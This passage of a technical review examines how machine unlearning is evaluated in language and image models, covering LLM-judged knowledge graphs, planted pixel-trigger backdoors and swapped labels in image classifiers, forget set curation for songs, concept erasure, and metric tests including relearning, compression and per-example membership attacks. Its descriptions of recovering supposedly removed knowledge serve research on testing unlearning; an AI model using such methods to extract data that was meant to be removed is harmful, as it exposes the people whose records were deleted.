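A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then acts as judge. It sees the graph and the target fact and rates from 0 to 5 how confidently the graph supports the target, under instructions to use no outside knowledge. If $f$ is that rating, $G_e$ the graph for target $e$ before unlearning and $G'_e$ the graph afterwards, the effectiveness score is the average of

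$$\frac{f(G_e, e) - f(G'_e, e)}{f(G_e, e)}.$$

A drop from 5 to 4 gives 0.2, and 1 means nothing in the graph still supports the target. For comparison, the researchers also compute the score when the judge sees only the target fact and the model's confidence in it.

The experiments covered five methods and two models. Each method fine-tuned either all the parameters or a small added set (an *adapter*), with the forget set written either as plain sentences or as questions. That makes 40 settings, and the table below shows six of them. NegGrad+ works like gradient difference. SCRUB trains the model to match the original model's outputs except on the forget set. The last column gives the share of answers about neighbouring facts outside the graph that stayed the same.

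| Setting | Listed fact alone | With related facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, SCRUB, adapter, sentences | 0.21 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama 3, NPO, adapter, questions | 0.69 | 0.59 | 94% |
| Llama 3, SCRUB, all parameters, questions | 0.96 | 0.66 | 15% |
| Llama 3, NegGrad+, all parameters, questions | 0.96 | 0.90 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5, NegGrad+, all parameters, sentences | 0.70 | 0.53 | 85% |
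| Qwen2.5, SCRUB, all parameters, questions | 0.96 | 0.94 | 61% |

The score fell in all 40 settings once the judge could see the related facts, which is strong evidence that testing only the listed fact makes a method look better than it is. Wei and colleagues report the size of the fall as a percentage, and more than half of the settings lost over 30%. But many of those started close to zero, where a tiny change is a large percentage. In absolute terms, the median fall was about 0.08, and only one setting, SCRUB on Llama 3, lost more than 0.2, falling from 0.96 to 0.66.

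In most settings, the method had barely removed the listed fact itself. Only 12 of the 40 settings scored above 0.5 on it, and ten of those changed more than a fifth of the model's neighbouring answers. The other two, NPO on Llama 3 and NegGrad+ on Qwen2.5, are both in the table. They still scored above 0.5 with the related facts included, so deductions removed some but not most of their success.

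The last column may also overstate how much other knowledge the methods preserve, because it counts any unchanged answer, including a "No" or an "Unknown" about a true fact that the model never knew. In the NPO setting on Llama 3, only 6% of the graph survived unlearning, even though 94% of the neighbouring answers stayed the same. The graph contains only facts that the model had confidently confirmed, so it is probably the better measure of how much knowledge the model lost.

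### What the judge can infer

In one of the paper's examples, the target fact is that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's uncertainty about this fact from 0.25 to 1.13, above the threshold of 1, and the researchers call the fact effectively unlearned. But the model still confirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and the judge could infer the target from those two facts.

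It's a reasonable guess, but the firm might have designed a different building for the same owner. The judge also has an easier task than a real attacker, because it is given the target and only has to decide whether the graph supports it. An attacker with only the two facts would have to think of the right building and the right relation. Testing the judge on false targets with equally suggestive graphs would show how often it approves a plausible guess.

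The model may also still retain much of the listed fact. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 72% and splits the rest evenly among the other answers has an uncertainty of about 1.13.

Wei and colleagues checked the judge in other ways. It never used outside knowledge in the 50 cases they read, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. The students tended to miss routes through graphs of 50 to 100 facts, while the judge sometimes missed deductions with several steps. This is good evidence that the judge follows its instructions much as a careful person would, though the students, like the judge, knew the target.

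### Whether the model makes the deduction itself

Both experiments measure what somebody could deduce from the facts left in the model. The family test makes these deductions with rules, and the graph test uses a separate model. Neither tests whether the unlearned model can make the deductions itself.

Their results suggest that models often don't deduce an answer from other facts they know. Gradient ascent removed a listed fact from the family models while nearly everything else survived. If the models had deduced relationships whenever a question called for it, they would probably have worked the answer out again from the supporting facts. Similarly, in the B+H Architects example, the model was confident of both premises but unsure of the conclusion. This evidence is indirect, since unlearning may have suppressed the answer itself rather than the ability to reach it. The questions also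 called for an immediate answer, and a model might do better if it first wrote out what it knew about the people involved.

*Breaking Chains* (2024) tested unlearned models on multi-step questions. After NPO removed one of the facts each question depended on, Llama 3.1 8B still gave the answer to 90.0% of the questions, down from 98.1%.

This test runs in the opposite direction from the family example, where the method removes a conclusion and leaves the premises. Here the method is meant to remove a premise, such as who runs Tesla, and the tester asks a question that depends on it, such as where the head of Tesla was born. A right answer may mean that the premise is still in the model and that unlearning only blocked the direct question. The model may also have read the whole answer in its training data and not need the premise. The 90.0% is therefore strong evidence that forgetting the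 answer to a direct question doesn't carry over to longer questions, but it doesn't show that the model rebuilt a fact it had lost.

Two newer benchmarks include more kinds of questions. *GONE* (2026) uses chains of facts from Wikidata, such as from a film to its director to the director's country, and adds inverse questions, which give the answer and ask for the subject. It limits strict scoring to Wikidata because looser relations, such as what an object is used for, seldom have a single right answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) criticizes earlier multi-step benchmarks for relying mainly on simple chains. It covers other logical structures, as well as attempts to recover the removed knowledge.

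### When blocking deductions is worth the cost

For a data-level request, being able to deduce the fact isn't a failure, because a model retrained without the sentence about A and C would still contain both parent facts. But Wei and colleagues' judge would lower that model's score. Blocking the deduction would also mean deleting true facts about B, who may have made no request.

A knowledge-level request is different, because an attacker who can deduce a dangerous fact from three harmless ones has what the developer wanted to hide. But some premises are too useful to delete. Wei and colleagues point out that a model could deduce that Mount Fuji is a volcano from its summit crater and the general fact that volcanic activity forms craters. A developer could block this by removing either the fact that Mount Fuji has a crater or what the model knows about craters in general. Wu and colleagues'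 recall measure gives a full score for removing any minimal set of facts that blocks the deduction, and their accuracy measure counts every other fact equally, so neither would distinguish a deletion that affects one mountain from one that affects them all.

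## When the list of examples or prompts to remove is incomplete

Finding all the examples behind an unwanted behaviour can be as hard as finding the other facts that let people deduce a removed fact. A developer may know of only a tenth of the mislabelled images in a training set, a few of the web pages that quote a song, or one of the many prompts that make an image generator draw a horse. Unlearning then has to work from a sample of what should be removed. With mislabelled images, a tester at least knows what the right result would be for the images the developer missed.

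### Corrupted training images

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, study a developer who learns after training that someone has tampered with the data. Checking every example would cost too much, so the developer inspects a random part and finds some of the tampered ones. *Corrective unlearning* means repairing the model from that partial list. If $S_m$ is the set of tampered examples and $S_f$ the part that the developer has found, the identified fraction is

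$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}.$$

The researchers tampered with the training data of image classifiers in two ways. In the planted-trigger test, they whitened about three pixels in the corner of some images and gave all those images the same label. The trained classifier then gives that label to any picture with the white patch. In the swapped-label test, they swapped the labels of half the cat pictures and half the dog pictures, which makes the classifier confuse the two animals.

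Their main score is *corrected accuracy*,

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}} = P\left(M_u(x) = y \mid x \in \mathcal{D}_m\right),$$

where $M_u$ is the unlearned model, $y$ the true label and $\mathcal{D}_m$ the kind of image that the tampering affects. For the trigger, these are new pictures with the white patch. For the swapped labels, they are new pictures of cats and dogs. The model has never trained on any of them, and the right answer is known, since a truck with a white patch is still a truck. Nobody had an answer of this sort for the sentences derived from Book X, because it was unclear how probable they should be after unlearning.

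A score on the listed images can be misleading. One of the methods, BadT, trains the model to give random answers on those images. It would do well on a score that counted changed answers, but random answers are usually wrong, and BadT's corrected accuracy was poor in both tests.

### How complete the list has to be

Goel and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1. When the list was complete, retraining from scratch without the listed images gave the best results. With less than 80% of the triggered images on the list, retraining didn't help. Only 500 images, 1% of the training data, had the trigger, so with 80% of them listed, 100 would still be in the data. The researchers saw similar trends when they planted only 100 triggered images, so 100 is probably enough to teach a model the trigger.

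For swapped labels, retraining improved steadily as the list grew. The difference makes sense because the training data includes correctly labelled cats and dogs that counteract the mislabelled ones, but no images that counteract the white patch.

In both tests, retraining without the listed examples would satisfy a data-level request. It would not meet the developer's goal, because the remaining data still contains related information. Xu and colleagues could recover a deleted picture for the same reason, since altered copies of it had stayed in the data.

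One method, *Selective Synaptic Dampening* (SSD), did better than retraining. It estimates how much each parameter matters for the listed images and for the remaining data, then shrinks the parameters that matter disproportionately for the listed images. SSD removed the trigger's effect when only 10% of the triggered images had been identified. But it did not reduce the effect of the swapped labels, and in the trigger test it lowered accuracy on unaffected images by 8.9 points on one dataset and 3.3 on another.

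To find the reason, the researchers examined the ratio that SSD uses to choose parameters. In the trigger test, a few parameters had ratios of around 800, while none reached 200 in the swapped-label test. A trigger seems to depend on a few parameters that SSD can find from a small sample, whereas the confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many.

A partial list can therefore be enough, but success on one kind of corruption is weak evidence of success on another. The number of classes matters too. On medical scans with only two labels, SCRUB also removed the trigger when given a short list. It pushes the model away from its old answers on the listed images, and with two labels, moving away from the wrong one means moving toward the right one.

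Choosing a method's settings is harder than these results suggest, because a developer often can't measure corrected accuracy. Goel and colleagues instead chose settings by averaging ordinary accuracy with the share of listed images whose classification changed, so their choice depended partly on a forget-set metric. SSD was very sensitive to its settings, and only a few of the settings that best preserved accuracy removed the trigger.

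Tests on new images can also miss a problem. When the researchers swapped very few labels, the classifier showed no clear fault on new images of cats and dogs but still mislabelled the tampered training images. They recommend testing on both kinds of image.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when the list covers less than 80% of the corrupted data. SSD's result on triggers is an exception. In practice the list may also need to be longer than in these experiments, because Goel and colleagues drew theirs at random from the tampered images. A real list probably contains too many of the obvious cases, and perhaps some clean images flagged by mistake.

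### From a song title to a forget set

Someone who wants a model to stop reciting a song can name the song but usually can't say which training documents taught it to the model. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, call identifying those documents *forget set curation* and built a benchmark for it, CleanSlate, from 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. The request is narrower than the one for Book X, because the model should stop reproducing the text but keep what it knows about the work. For instance, it shouldn't continue a page of the first Harry Potter novel, but it should still know that Harry sleeps in the cupboard under the stairs.

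The researchers found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in unlikely places, such as a code file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. In one collection of training text, exact matches of five or more words covered 94.2% of the song and came from at least 147 documents. Lyrics can also appear in text collected before a song's release. About 20% of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd appears in an earlier collection because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

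To measure recitation, Jha and colleagues slide a 200-character window along each work and split each window into a 100-character prefix and a 100-character suffix. A window is *extractable* if the model, given the prefix $x$, assigns the exact suffix $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ of at least 0.001. At this threshold, the model would produce the suffix about once in a thousand tries. Suppression is the percentage by which unlearning reduces the number of extractable windows. For most models, the unlearning request covers 50 works that the model can partly recite. The model's ability to recite all other works should stay the same.

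This score can be high even for text a model hasn't memorised. Two models gave high probabilities to parts of The Weeknd's "Drive", which came out after their training. The chorus is so repetitive that the prefix given to the model nearly contains the suffix it has to predict. Some passages of a song like this would still be extractable from a model retrained without it, so suppressing all of them may go further than retraining would.

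### Text matching and the scored passages

The researchers built forget sets in four ways. Two used BM25, a standard keyword search, on different collections of training text, and a third used Infini-gram-mini, which finds exact matches. The fourth, the *evaluation-aware* forget set, consists of the same text windows that the benchmark uses to score the requested works. The table gives averages over six models after unlearning with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. General ability is the average of six tests that include mathematics, code and reading comprehension.

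| Forget set | Requested works suppressed | Other works suppressed | Factual questions, points | General ability, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining text | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| BM25, later training text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Infini-gram-mini, later training text | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Evaluation-aware | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

Text matching suppressed about a fifth of the passages requested for removal and a slightly larger share of the passages that weren't. The evaluation-aware set suppressed nearly everything, including most of the other works, and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's general ability by an average of 10.4 points.

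The 99.4% is strictly a forget-set metric, because the method trained on the exact windows that the benchmark scores. The text-matching figures are closer to a held-out test, because the method trained on whatever the search found. For the largest model, the evaluation-aware forget set is also much larger, with 67,323 windows compared with 2,737 in the first BM25 set, so training on it took many more steps. But size doesn't fully explain the difference in suppression, since the second BM25 set is about twice as large as the first and training on it suppressed no more.

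The unlearning method affected the results more than the first table suggests. Jha and colleagues ran RMU and UNDIAL on the same forget sets. UNDIAL trains a model to copy its own earlier predictions, but with the listed token made much less likely. These results are averages over three of the six models.

| Forget set | Method | Requested works suppressed | Other works suppressed | General ability, points |
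|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining text | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| BM25, pretraining text | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| BM25, pretraining text | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Evaluation-aware | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

With UNDIAL, training on passages found by keyword search works almost as well as training on the scored passages. So the weak suppression in the first table comes from combining keyword search with SimNPO at those settings. The settings may explain much of it, because UNDIAL went through the forget set twice and SimNPO only once. SimNPO's forgetting term also had an eighth of the weight of UNDIAL's, although weights on different losses aren't strictly comparable.

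No combination removed the requested works without affecting the others. Jha and colleagues attribute this to text that the works share, such as stock phrases. The model may instead have simply learned to stop reciting, because the retain set in every run consisted of 1,646 rows of Wikipedia text, and nothing in training rewarded the model for continuing to recite other songs. Repeating the experiment with some of those songs in the retain set would help to separate the two explanations.

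General tests would not have revealed the problem. After unlearning with UNDIAL and the evaluation-aware set, average ability was unchanged, but the model had lost 84% of the extractable passages from works outside the request.

That loss is damage only for some works. Most of the 50 books come from Project Gutenberg, a library of mainly public-domain texts, and a user might well want a model to quote them. But a developer would probably be relieved if the model also stopped reciting other copyrighted songs. CleanSlate counts both losses as equally bad.

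### Direct and indirect prompts

With image generators, the incomplete list is usually a list of prompts. A developer can train a model to stop drawing horses when a prompt contains the word "horse", but the model may still draw one when a user asks for a jockey at the racetrack. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, tested 13 unlearning methods on such indirect prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model. They wrote the prompts from words that often occur near the target's name in image captions, without using the name itself.

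An image classifier, CLIP, assigned each picture one of 65 labels. The main scores are:

- *Unlearning accuracy*, the share of images from direct prompts that CLIP does not label as the target.
- *Indirect recovery rate*, the share of images from indirect prompts that it does label as the target.
- *Neighbour preservation*, which measures how well the model still draws related concepts, such as a donkey after the removal of "horse".

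If $N$ is the set of neighbours and $\text{Acc}(c')$ the share of images requested as $c'$ that CLIP labels as $c'$, neighbour preservation is

$$\text{NP} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{c' \in N} \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{after}}(c')}{\text{Acc}_{\text{before}}(c')}.$$

The table gives averages over five targets: dog, bear, horse, cat and castle.

| Method | Unlearning accuracy | Indirect recovery | Neighbour preservation |
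|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 98.5% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

The paper's summary lists STEREO's unlearning accuracy as 99.8%, but the paper's figures for the five targets average 98.5%. None of the 13 methods had both an average unlearning accuracy above 90% and an average neighbour preservation above 80%. TRUST came closest, with 94.2% and 76.4%.

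The rate at which indirect prompts recover a removed concept should be compared with the original model's rate. For dogs, the rate was only 27% in the original model and 30% after SEOT, so SEOT did nothing to reduce it. For castles, the low rate of 6.5% after SEOT was only 3 percentage points below the original model's 9.5%.

### The trade-off theorem

Wang and colleagues argue that no method can avoid this trade-off when concepts overlap inside the model. They define a concept's *region* as the set of activations at one layer that lead to pictures of that concept. After widening every region by a small margin, they define the overlap $\kappa$ as the share of the target region's volume that other concepts' regions also cover.

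Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target after unlearning. Let $\gamma$ be a limit on how far unlearning moves the activations for prompts about other concepts, on average. The theorem states that

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L},$$

where $L$ is the most that the probability of a concept can change per unit of movement.

After unlearning, a prompt that always produced a horse must do so with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The probability must therefore fall by at least $1-\varepsilon$, which requires the activation to move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Prompts about other concepts whose activations lie in the overlap have to move just as far. If they make up at least a share $\kappa$ of all prompts about other concepts, the average movement across all those prompts is at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$. With $\varepsilon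 = 0.05$ and the paper's estimates of $L = 0.174$ and $\kappa = 0.81$ for horses, this minimum is 4.4. For castles, where the estimate of $\kappa$ is 0.27, it is 1.5.

This proof needs three assumptions:

1. Concept probabilities change smoothly with activations, at a rate of at most $L$.
2. Unlearning moves every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance, and the same holds in the margin around it.
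3. Prompts about other concepts land in the overlap at least a share $\kappa$ of the time.

Wang and colleagues report measurements in support of the smoothness and minimum-movement assumptions. The assumption about where prompts land appears only in the proof, and it is doubtful. $\kappa$ is a share of the horse region, which needn't match the share of other prompts that fall there. Only ten of the 64 other labels are candidate neighbours of "horse", so even if every prompt for those ten landed in the overlap, they would make up 16% of the prompts, well short of 81%. Averaging over the neighbours alone might repair the theorem, but it would require evidence about how often their prompts land in the overlap.

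The theorem also describes movement inside the model, not changes in its pictures. $L$ sets only an upper limit on how much a given movement can change the output, so even a large movement might change nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that removing horses must make pictures of donkeys worse.

The measurements are therefore the better evidence. STEREO's neighbour preservation fell from 32.0% for castles, which had the least estimated overlap, to 1.8% for dogs, which had the most. But four of those five targets have similar overlap estimates, between 0.77 and 0.89, and the estimate for castles rises from 0.27 to 0.77 when the researchers take it at an earlier step of image generation. They also tested four methods on five more targets. As the estimated overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83, average neighbour preservation fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%. The choice of method made a much larger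 difference. STEREO's neighbour preservation on these targets was between 16% and 27%, while the other three methods scored between 63% and 82%.

### Which neighbours should stay

Neighbour preservation counts every loss among the neighbours as damage. Wang and colleagues chose the neighbours by writing ten plausible candidates for each target and keeping those with the closest activations.

| Target | Estimated overlap | Neighbours that the model should still draw |
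|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | Puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever |
| Horse | 0.81 | Pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule |
| Cat | 0.77 | Kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah |
| Snake | 0.37 | Anaconda, boa, cobra, garter snake, king snake, python, rattlesnake |

Every neighbour of "dog" is also a dog, so a model that never drew a dog again would score zero on neighbour preservation. Unlearning accuracy has a related flaw. CLIP gives each picture a single label, so when a model responds to "a dog" with a recognisable labrador, CLIP can choose "labrador" over "dog", and the model then counts as having forgotten dogs. The researchers checked CLIP's reliability only by comparing the five main targets with one another. That shows CLIP can tell a dog from a castle, which is much easier than choosing between the labels "dog" and "labrador".

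The choice of neighbours can reverse the ranking of methods. For dogs, ESD had an unlearning accuracy of 75% and a neighbour preservation of 93.5%, while STEREO had 100% and 1.8%. The paper describes STEREO's result as effectively destroying the model's ability to draw related concepts. Someone who wanted no dogs in any picture would see STEREO's result as a nearly complete success and ESD's as a serious leak. But STEREO also kept only 64% of the model's accuracy on unrelated concepts such as cacti, which is a fault on either view.

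For horses, the list mixes the two kinds of neighbour. Ponies, mares, stallions and foals are horses, while donkeys, zebras and mules are not. If a requester wants no horses of any kind, a model that loses the four horses and keeps the other three animals has done what the requester asked, but its neighbour preservation is only 3/7, or 43%. A model that keeps the four horses and loses the other three has failed completely, but it scores 57%.

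Wang and colleagues recommend choosing neighbours by how much their activations overlap with the target's, but overlap doesn't indicate which neighbours the model should retain. The estimated overlap is 0.37 for "snake", whose neighbours are all snakes, and 0.77 for "cat", whose neighbours are mostly other species. The requester has to specify what to keep, as they would for the virology questions that WMDP's general-knowledge test counts as worth keeping.

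Before anyone runs the unlearning method, a tester could ask the requester which neighbouring concepts should go and which should stay. Scores on the first group would then count towards forgetting, and scores on the second towards preservation. The requester may have no view on some concepts, such as the mule, and the tester can report those separately.

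## Checking metrics on models whose training data is known

Nobody knows for certain what an unlearned model still contains, so it is hard to check whether a metric's result is right. Dorna and colleagues therefore test metrics on models that have never gone through unlearning and whose training data they chose. They know which of these models learned the target facts, so they can count a metric's mistakes.

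### Sixty models with and without the facts

The target facts come from TOFU's 10% forget set, which has 400 question-answer pairs about 20 invented authors. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on data that included these facts, and another 30 on data that didn't.

Ten of the informed models learned the facts from the original pairs, ten from pairs with reworded answers, and ten from biographies in the style of Wikipedia. Of the uninformed models, ten were trained only on the other 180 authors, ten on those authors plus the forget-set questions with wrong answers, and the last ten on biographies of real celebrities. This variety makes it harder for a metric to do well by accident. For instance, a metric that only detects familiar questions will give high scores to the models trained on wrong answers.

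*Faithfulness* is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. It equals the chance that a random informed model scores higher than a random uninformed one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{p \in P}\sum_{n \in N}\left[\mathbf{1}\{m(p) > m(n)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{m(p) = m(n)\}\right],$$

where $P$ is the informed group, $N$ the uninformed group and $m$ the metric. Suppose three informed models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three uninformed ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs, only 0.4 against 0.5 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A metric that can't tell the groups apart gets 0.5.

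With 30 models in each group, there are 900 pairs. A metric that recognised only the original wording, and did no better than chance on the 20 models that learned the facts in another form, would have an AUC of 0.67. A metric that performed at chance only on the models trained on the biographies would have an AUC of 0.83.

### Compression and relearning

If a metric indicates that the facts are gone and they come back when someone compresses the model, the metric missed them. Dorna and colleagues test for this with 4-bit compression, which stores each parameter as one of 16 values. Compression adds no information about the authors, but if unlearning changed a parameter only slightly, rounding can undo the change. Robustness to compression is

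$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},\, 1\right),$$

where both scores are for the unlearned model and a higher score means more knowledge. A rise from 0.10 to 0.125 gives 0.8, and a fall gives 1. (The paper's text labels the two scores the other way round, but its plots mark rises as the unreliable cases, which fits only this order.)

The other test trains the unlearned model on the whole forget set for one pass. Any model will learn something from that, so the researchers compare its gain with the gain of a retrained model:

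$$R = \min\left(\frac{m^{\text{retrained}}_{\text{after}} - m^{\text{retrained}}_{\text{before}}}{m^{\text{unlearned}}_{\text{after}} - m^{\text{unlearned}}_{\text{before}}},\, 1\right).$$

If the retrained model's score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the unlearned model's rises from 0.2 to 0.8, $R$ is 0.5. The unlearned model learned the facts twice as fast, which suggests that it still had some of them.

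This formula can also produce a false failure. Suppose the retrained model goes from 0.3 to 0.7, and an unlearned model goes from 0.1 to 0.7 because the method pushed it too low at first. Both end at 0.7, but $R$ is only 0.67 because the unlearned model started lower.

The unlearned models for these tests came from about 400 runs of eight methods. The researchers dropped any model that had lost more than 20% of its general usefulness, since nobody would deploy it. For each metric, they also dropped models that didn't qualify as unlearned under the cut-off that best separated the informed from the uninformed group. Each metric was therefore tested on a somewhat different set of models. For the compression test, they kept only models unlearned at a low learning rate, where rounding restores the most knowledge.

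They combine the results with the *harmonic mean*, $2xy/(x+y)$, which stays low if either number is low. Robustness is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

### Which metrics did well

These are nine of the 12 metrics. "Paraphrase probability" is the probability of a reworded answer.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
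|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Memorization accuracy | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrase probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference, Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference, loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
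| Membership inference, Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest, ranks first overall. Dorna and colleagues note that an earlier comparison of four metrics also favoured it. A model never trained on text about an author may guess the right profession, but it will rarely complete the exact sentence, so lucky guesses hardly affect the score.

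The truth ratio, defined here so that a higher value means more knowledge, separates the two groups best but does poorly on relearning. ROUGE puts about 190 of the 900 pairs in the wrong order. Scoring against a reworded answer raises the faithfulness of ROUGE to 0.89 but lowers that of probability from 0.82 to 0.71.

Two of the membership tests reach 0.93 on faithfulness but only 0.48 under compression, which means their scores roughly double. This may be less serious than it looks, because a ratio treats a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 the same as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8. Some of the low figures may come from scores that were tiny both before and after compression.

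The overall score, a harmonic mean, also penalises useless metrics less than the paper suggests. A metric that always returns the same number would have a faithfulness of 0.5, not zero. With perfect robustness, its overall score would be 0.67, level with Min-K% and above two of the other membership tests. An overall score below about 0.7 is therefore little reason to choose a metric, and the separate faithfulness and robustness scores are more informative.

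### What the sixty models leave out

The experiment used one small model and one benchmark, and Dorna and colleagues say the findings need extending to other settings. Two other features of the design matter more for the problem of false assurance.

None of the 60 models had gone through unlearning. The informed models had learned the facts and nothing had interfered since, so they are easy cases. Faithfulness doesn't test metrics on the harder case of a model that still has the facts but no longer outputs them. Only the compression and relearning tests do, and even extraction strength scores just 0.68 on relearning.

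The facts that define the two groups are also the facts in the forget set. An AUC of 0.92 shows that extraction strength usually distinguishes models that learned those 400 answers from models that didn't. It doesn't show that the metric would detect facts that the requester forgot to list, or knowledge that can be learned from the forget set but isn't stated in it, as in Jia and colleagues' sentences derived from Book X. Extraction strength might do badly in these cases, because it depends on exact wording. Researchers could test this by building the same two groups for a removal target larger than the forget set and scoring the metrics only on the unlisted part.

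### The same test with images

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text. The target facts come from a benchmark of pictures paired with questions about people. The researchers compared 13 metrics, including seven from the earlier test.

| Metric | Faithfulness, text only | Faithfulness, images and text | Relearning, text only | Relearning, images and text |
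|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Loss | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| zlib ratio | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

The second test ranks the metrics differently. On faithfulness, the truth ratio drops from first to fifth of the seven, while ROUGE rises from last to second. BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a reply shares with the reference, has the best overall score of the 13 metrics at 0.95, followed by ROUGE at 0.92. Neither extraction strength nor memorization accuracy was among the 13, so the top metric from the first test has no result in the second. Min-K%++ comes last overall in both tests, and Min-K% is again weak on relearning.

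The success of BLEU and ROUGE may be partly due to how Chen and colleagues built their groups. For one of their informed sets, they told a language model to reword only the questions and leave the answers unchanged. Dorna and colleagues reworded the answers. A metric that counts shared words works better when the model learned the answer in the reference's own words.

The compression scores are much higher in the new test (0.96 for Min-K%, compared with 0.48 before), but they aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues apply the ratio to a score for how much the model has forgotten, while the first test applied it to a score for how much the model knows. If compression doubles a knowledge score from 0.05 to 0.10, the ratio is 0.5. The corresponding forgetting scores are 0.95 and 0.90, which give a ratio of about 0.95. The relearning formula uses differences, which are the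 same on either scale, so the relearning columns can be compared.

Fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice accuracy did poorly, with faithfulness scores of 0.63 and 0.60. This may be partly because training barely taught the models to fill in the blanks, in which case accuracy can't distinguish models trained on the target facts from those that weren't. In the paper's comparison of unlearning methods, the model trained on those facts filled in 13.5% of the blanks correctly, and a model trained without them filled in 12.5%. The average probability of the right answer differed more, at 0.50 for the first model and 0.25 for the second, and probability was among the more faithful metrics.

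### The retrained model as the target

Even a metric that faithfully measures knowledge doesn't tell a developer how low the score should be after unlearning. Dorna and colleagues faced this problem when they ranked eight unlearning methods. They combined their four best knowledge metrics into a forgetting score, where higher means more forgotten. The model retrained without the forget set scores only 0.31, because it can guess some answers, while gradient difference scores 0.97.

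The researchers also computed a privacy score, which is high when membership tests give the same results on the unlearned model as on the retrained one. Gradient difference scores only 0.003 on it. Including privacy in the overall score moves gradient difference from first of the eight methods, at 0.87, to last, at 0.009. SimNPO then ranks first, with a forgetting score of 0.32 that almost matches the retrained model's. SimNPO's result is better for a data-level request, but someone who wants dangerous facts removed might well choose gradient difference.

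An unlearned model can match the retrained model on average and still leave some people's records exposed. Suppose 200 people ask for removal, and a membership attack does no better than chance on 180 of them but is always right about the other 20. Its average accuracy is 55%, which looks close to perfect privacy. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) list this kind of average-case score among the pitfalls of current evaluations.

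### An attack fitted to each example

The usual membership attack applies one rule to every record. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this misses. As an invented example, consider two photographs of dogs. One is so typical that any classifier recognises it with 95% confidence. The other is odd, and models that never trained on it give the right label 20% confidence, while models that trained on it and then unlearned it give 50%. An attack with a single cut-off at 70% would class the typical photograph as seen, whether or not the model had trained on it, and the odd one as never seen. An attacker who knew that 20% was normal for the odd photograph would find 50% suspiciously high.

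Their attack, U-LiRA, learns what is normal for each example. The attacker trains many models of the same kind, some of which learned and then unlearned the example and some of which never saw it. For each model, the attacker converts the confidence $p$ in the right label to $o = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and fits a bell curve to each group. The probability that the model under attack once trained on the example is then

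$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2) + \mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_n, \sigma_n^2)},$$

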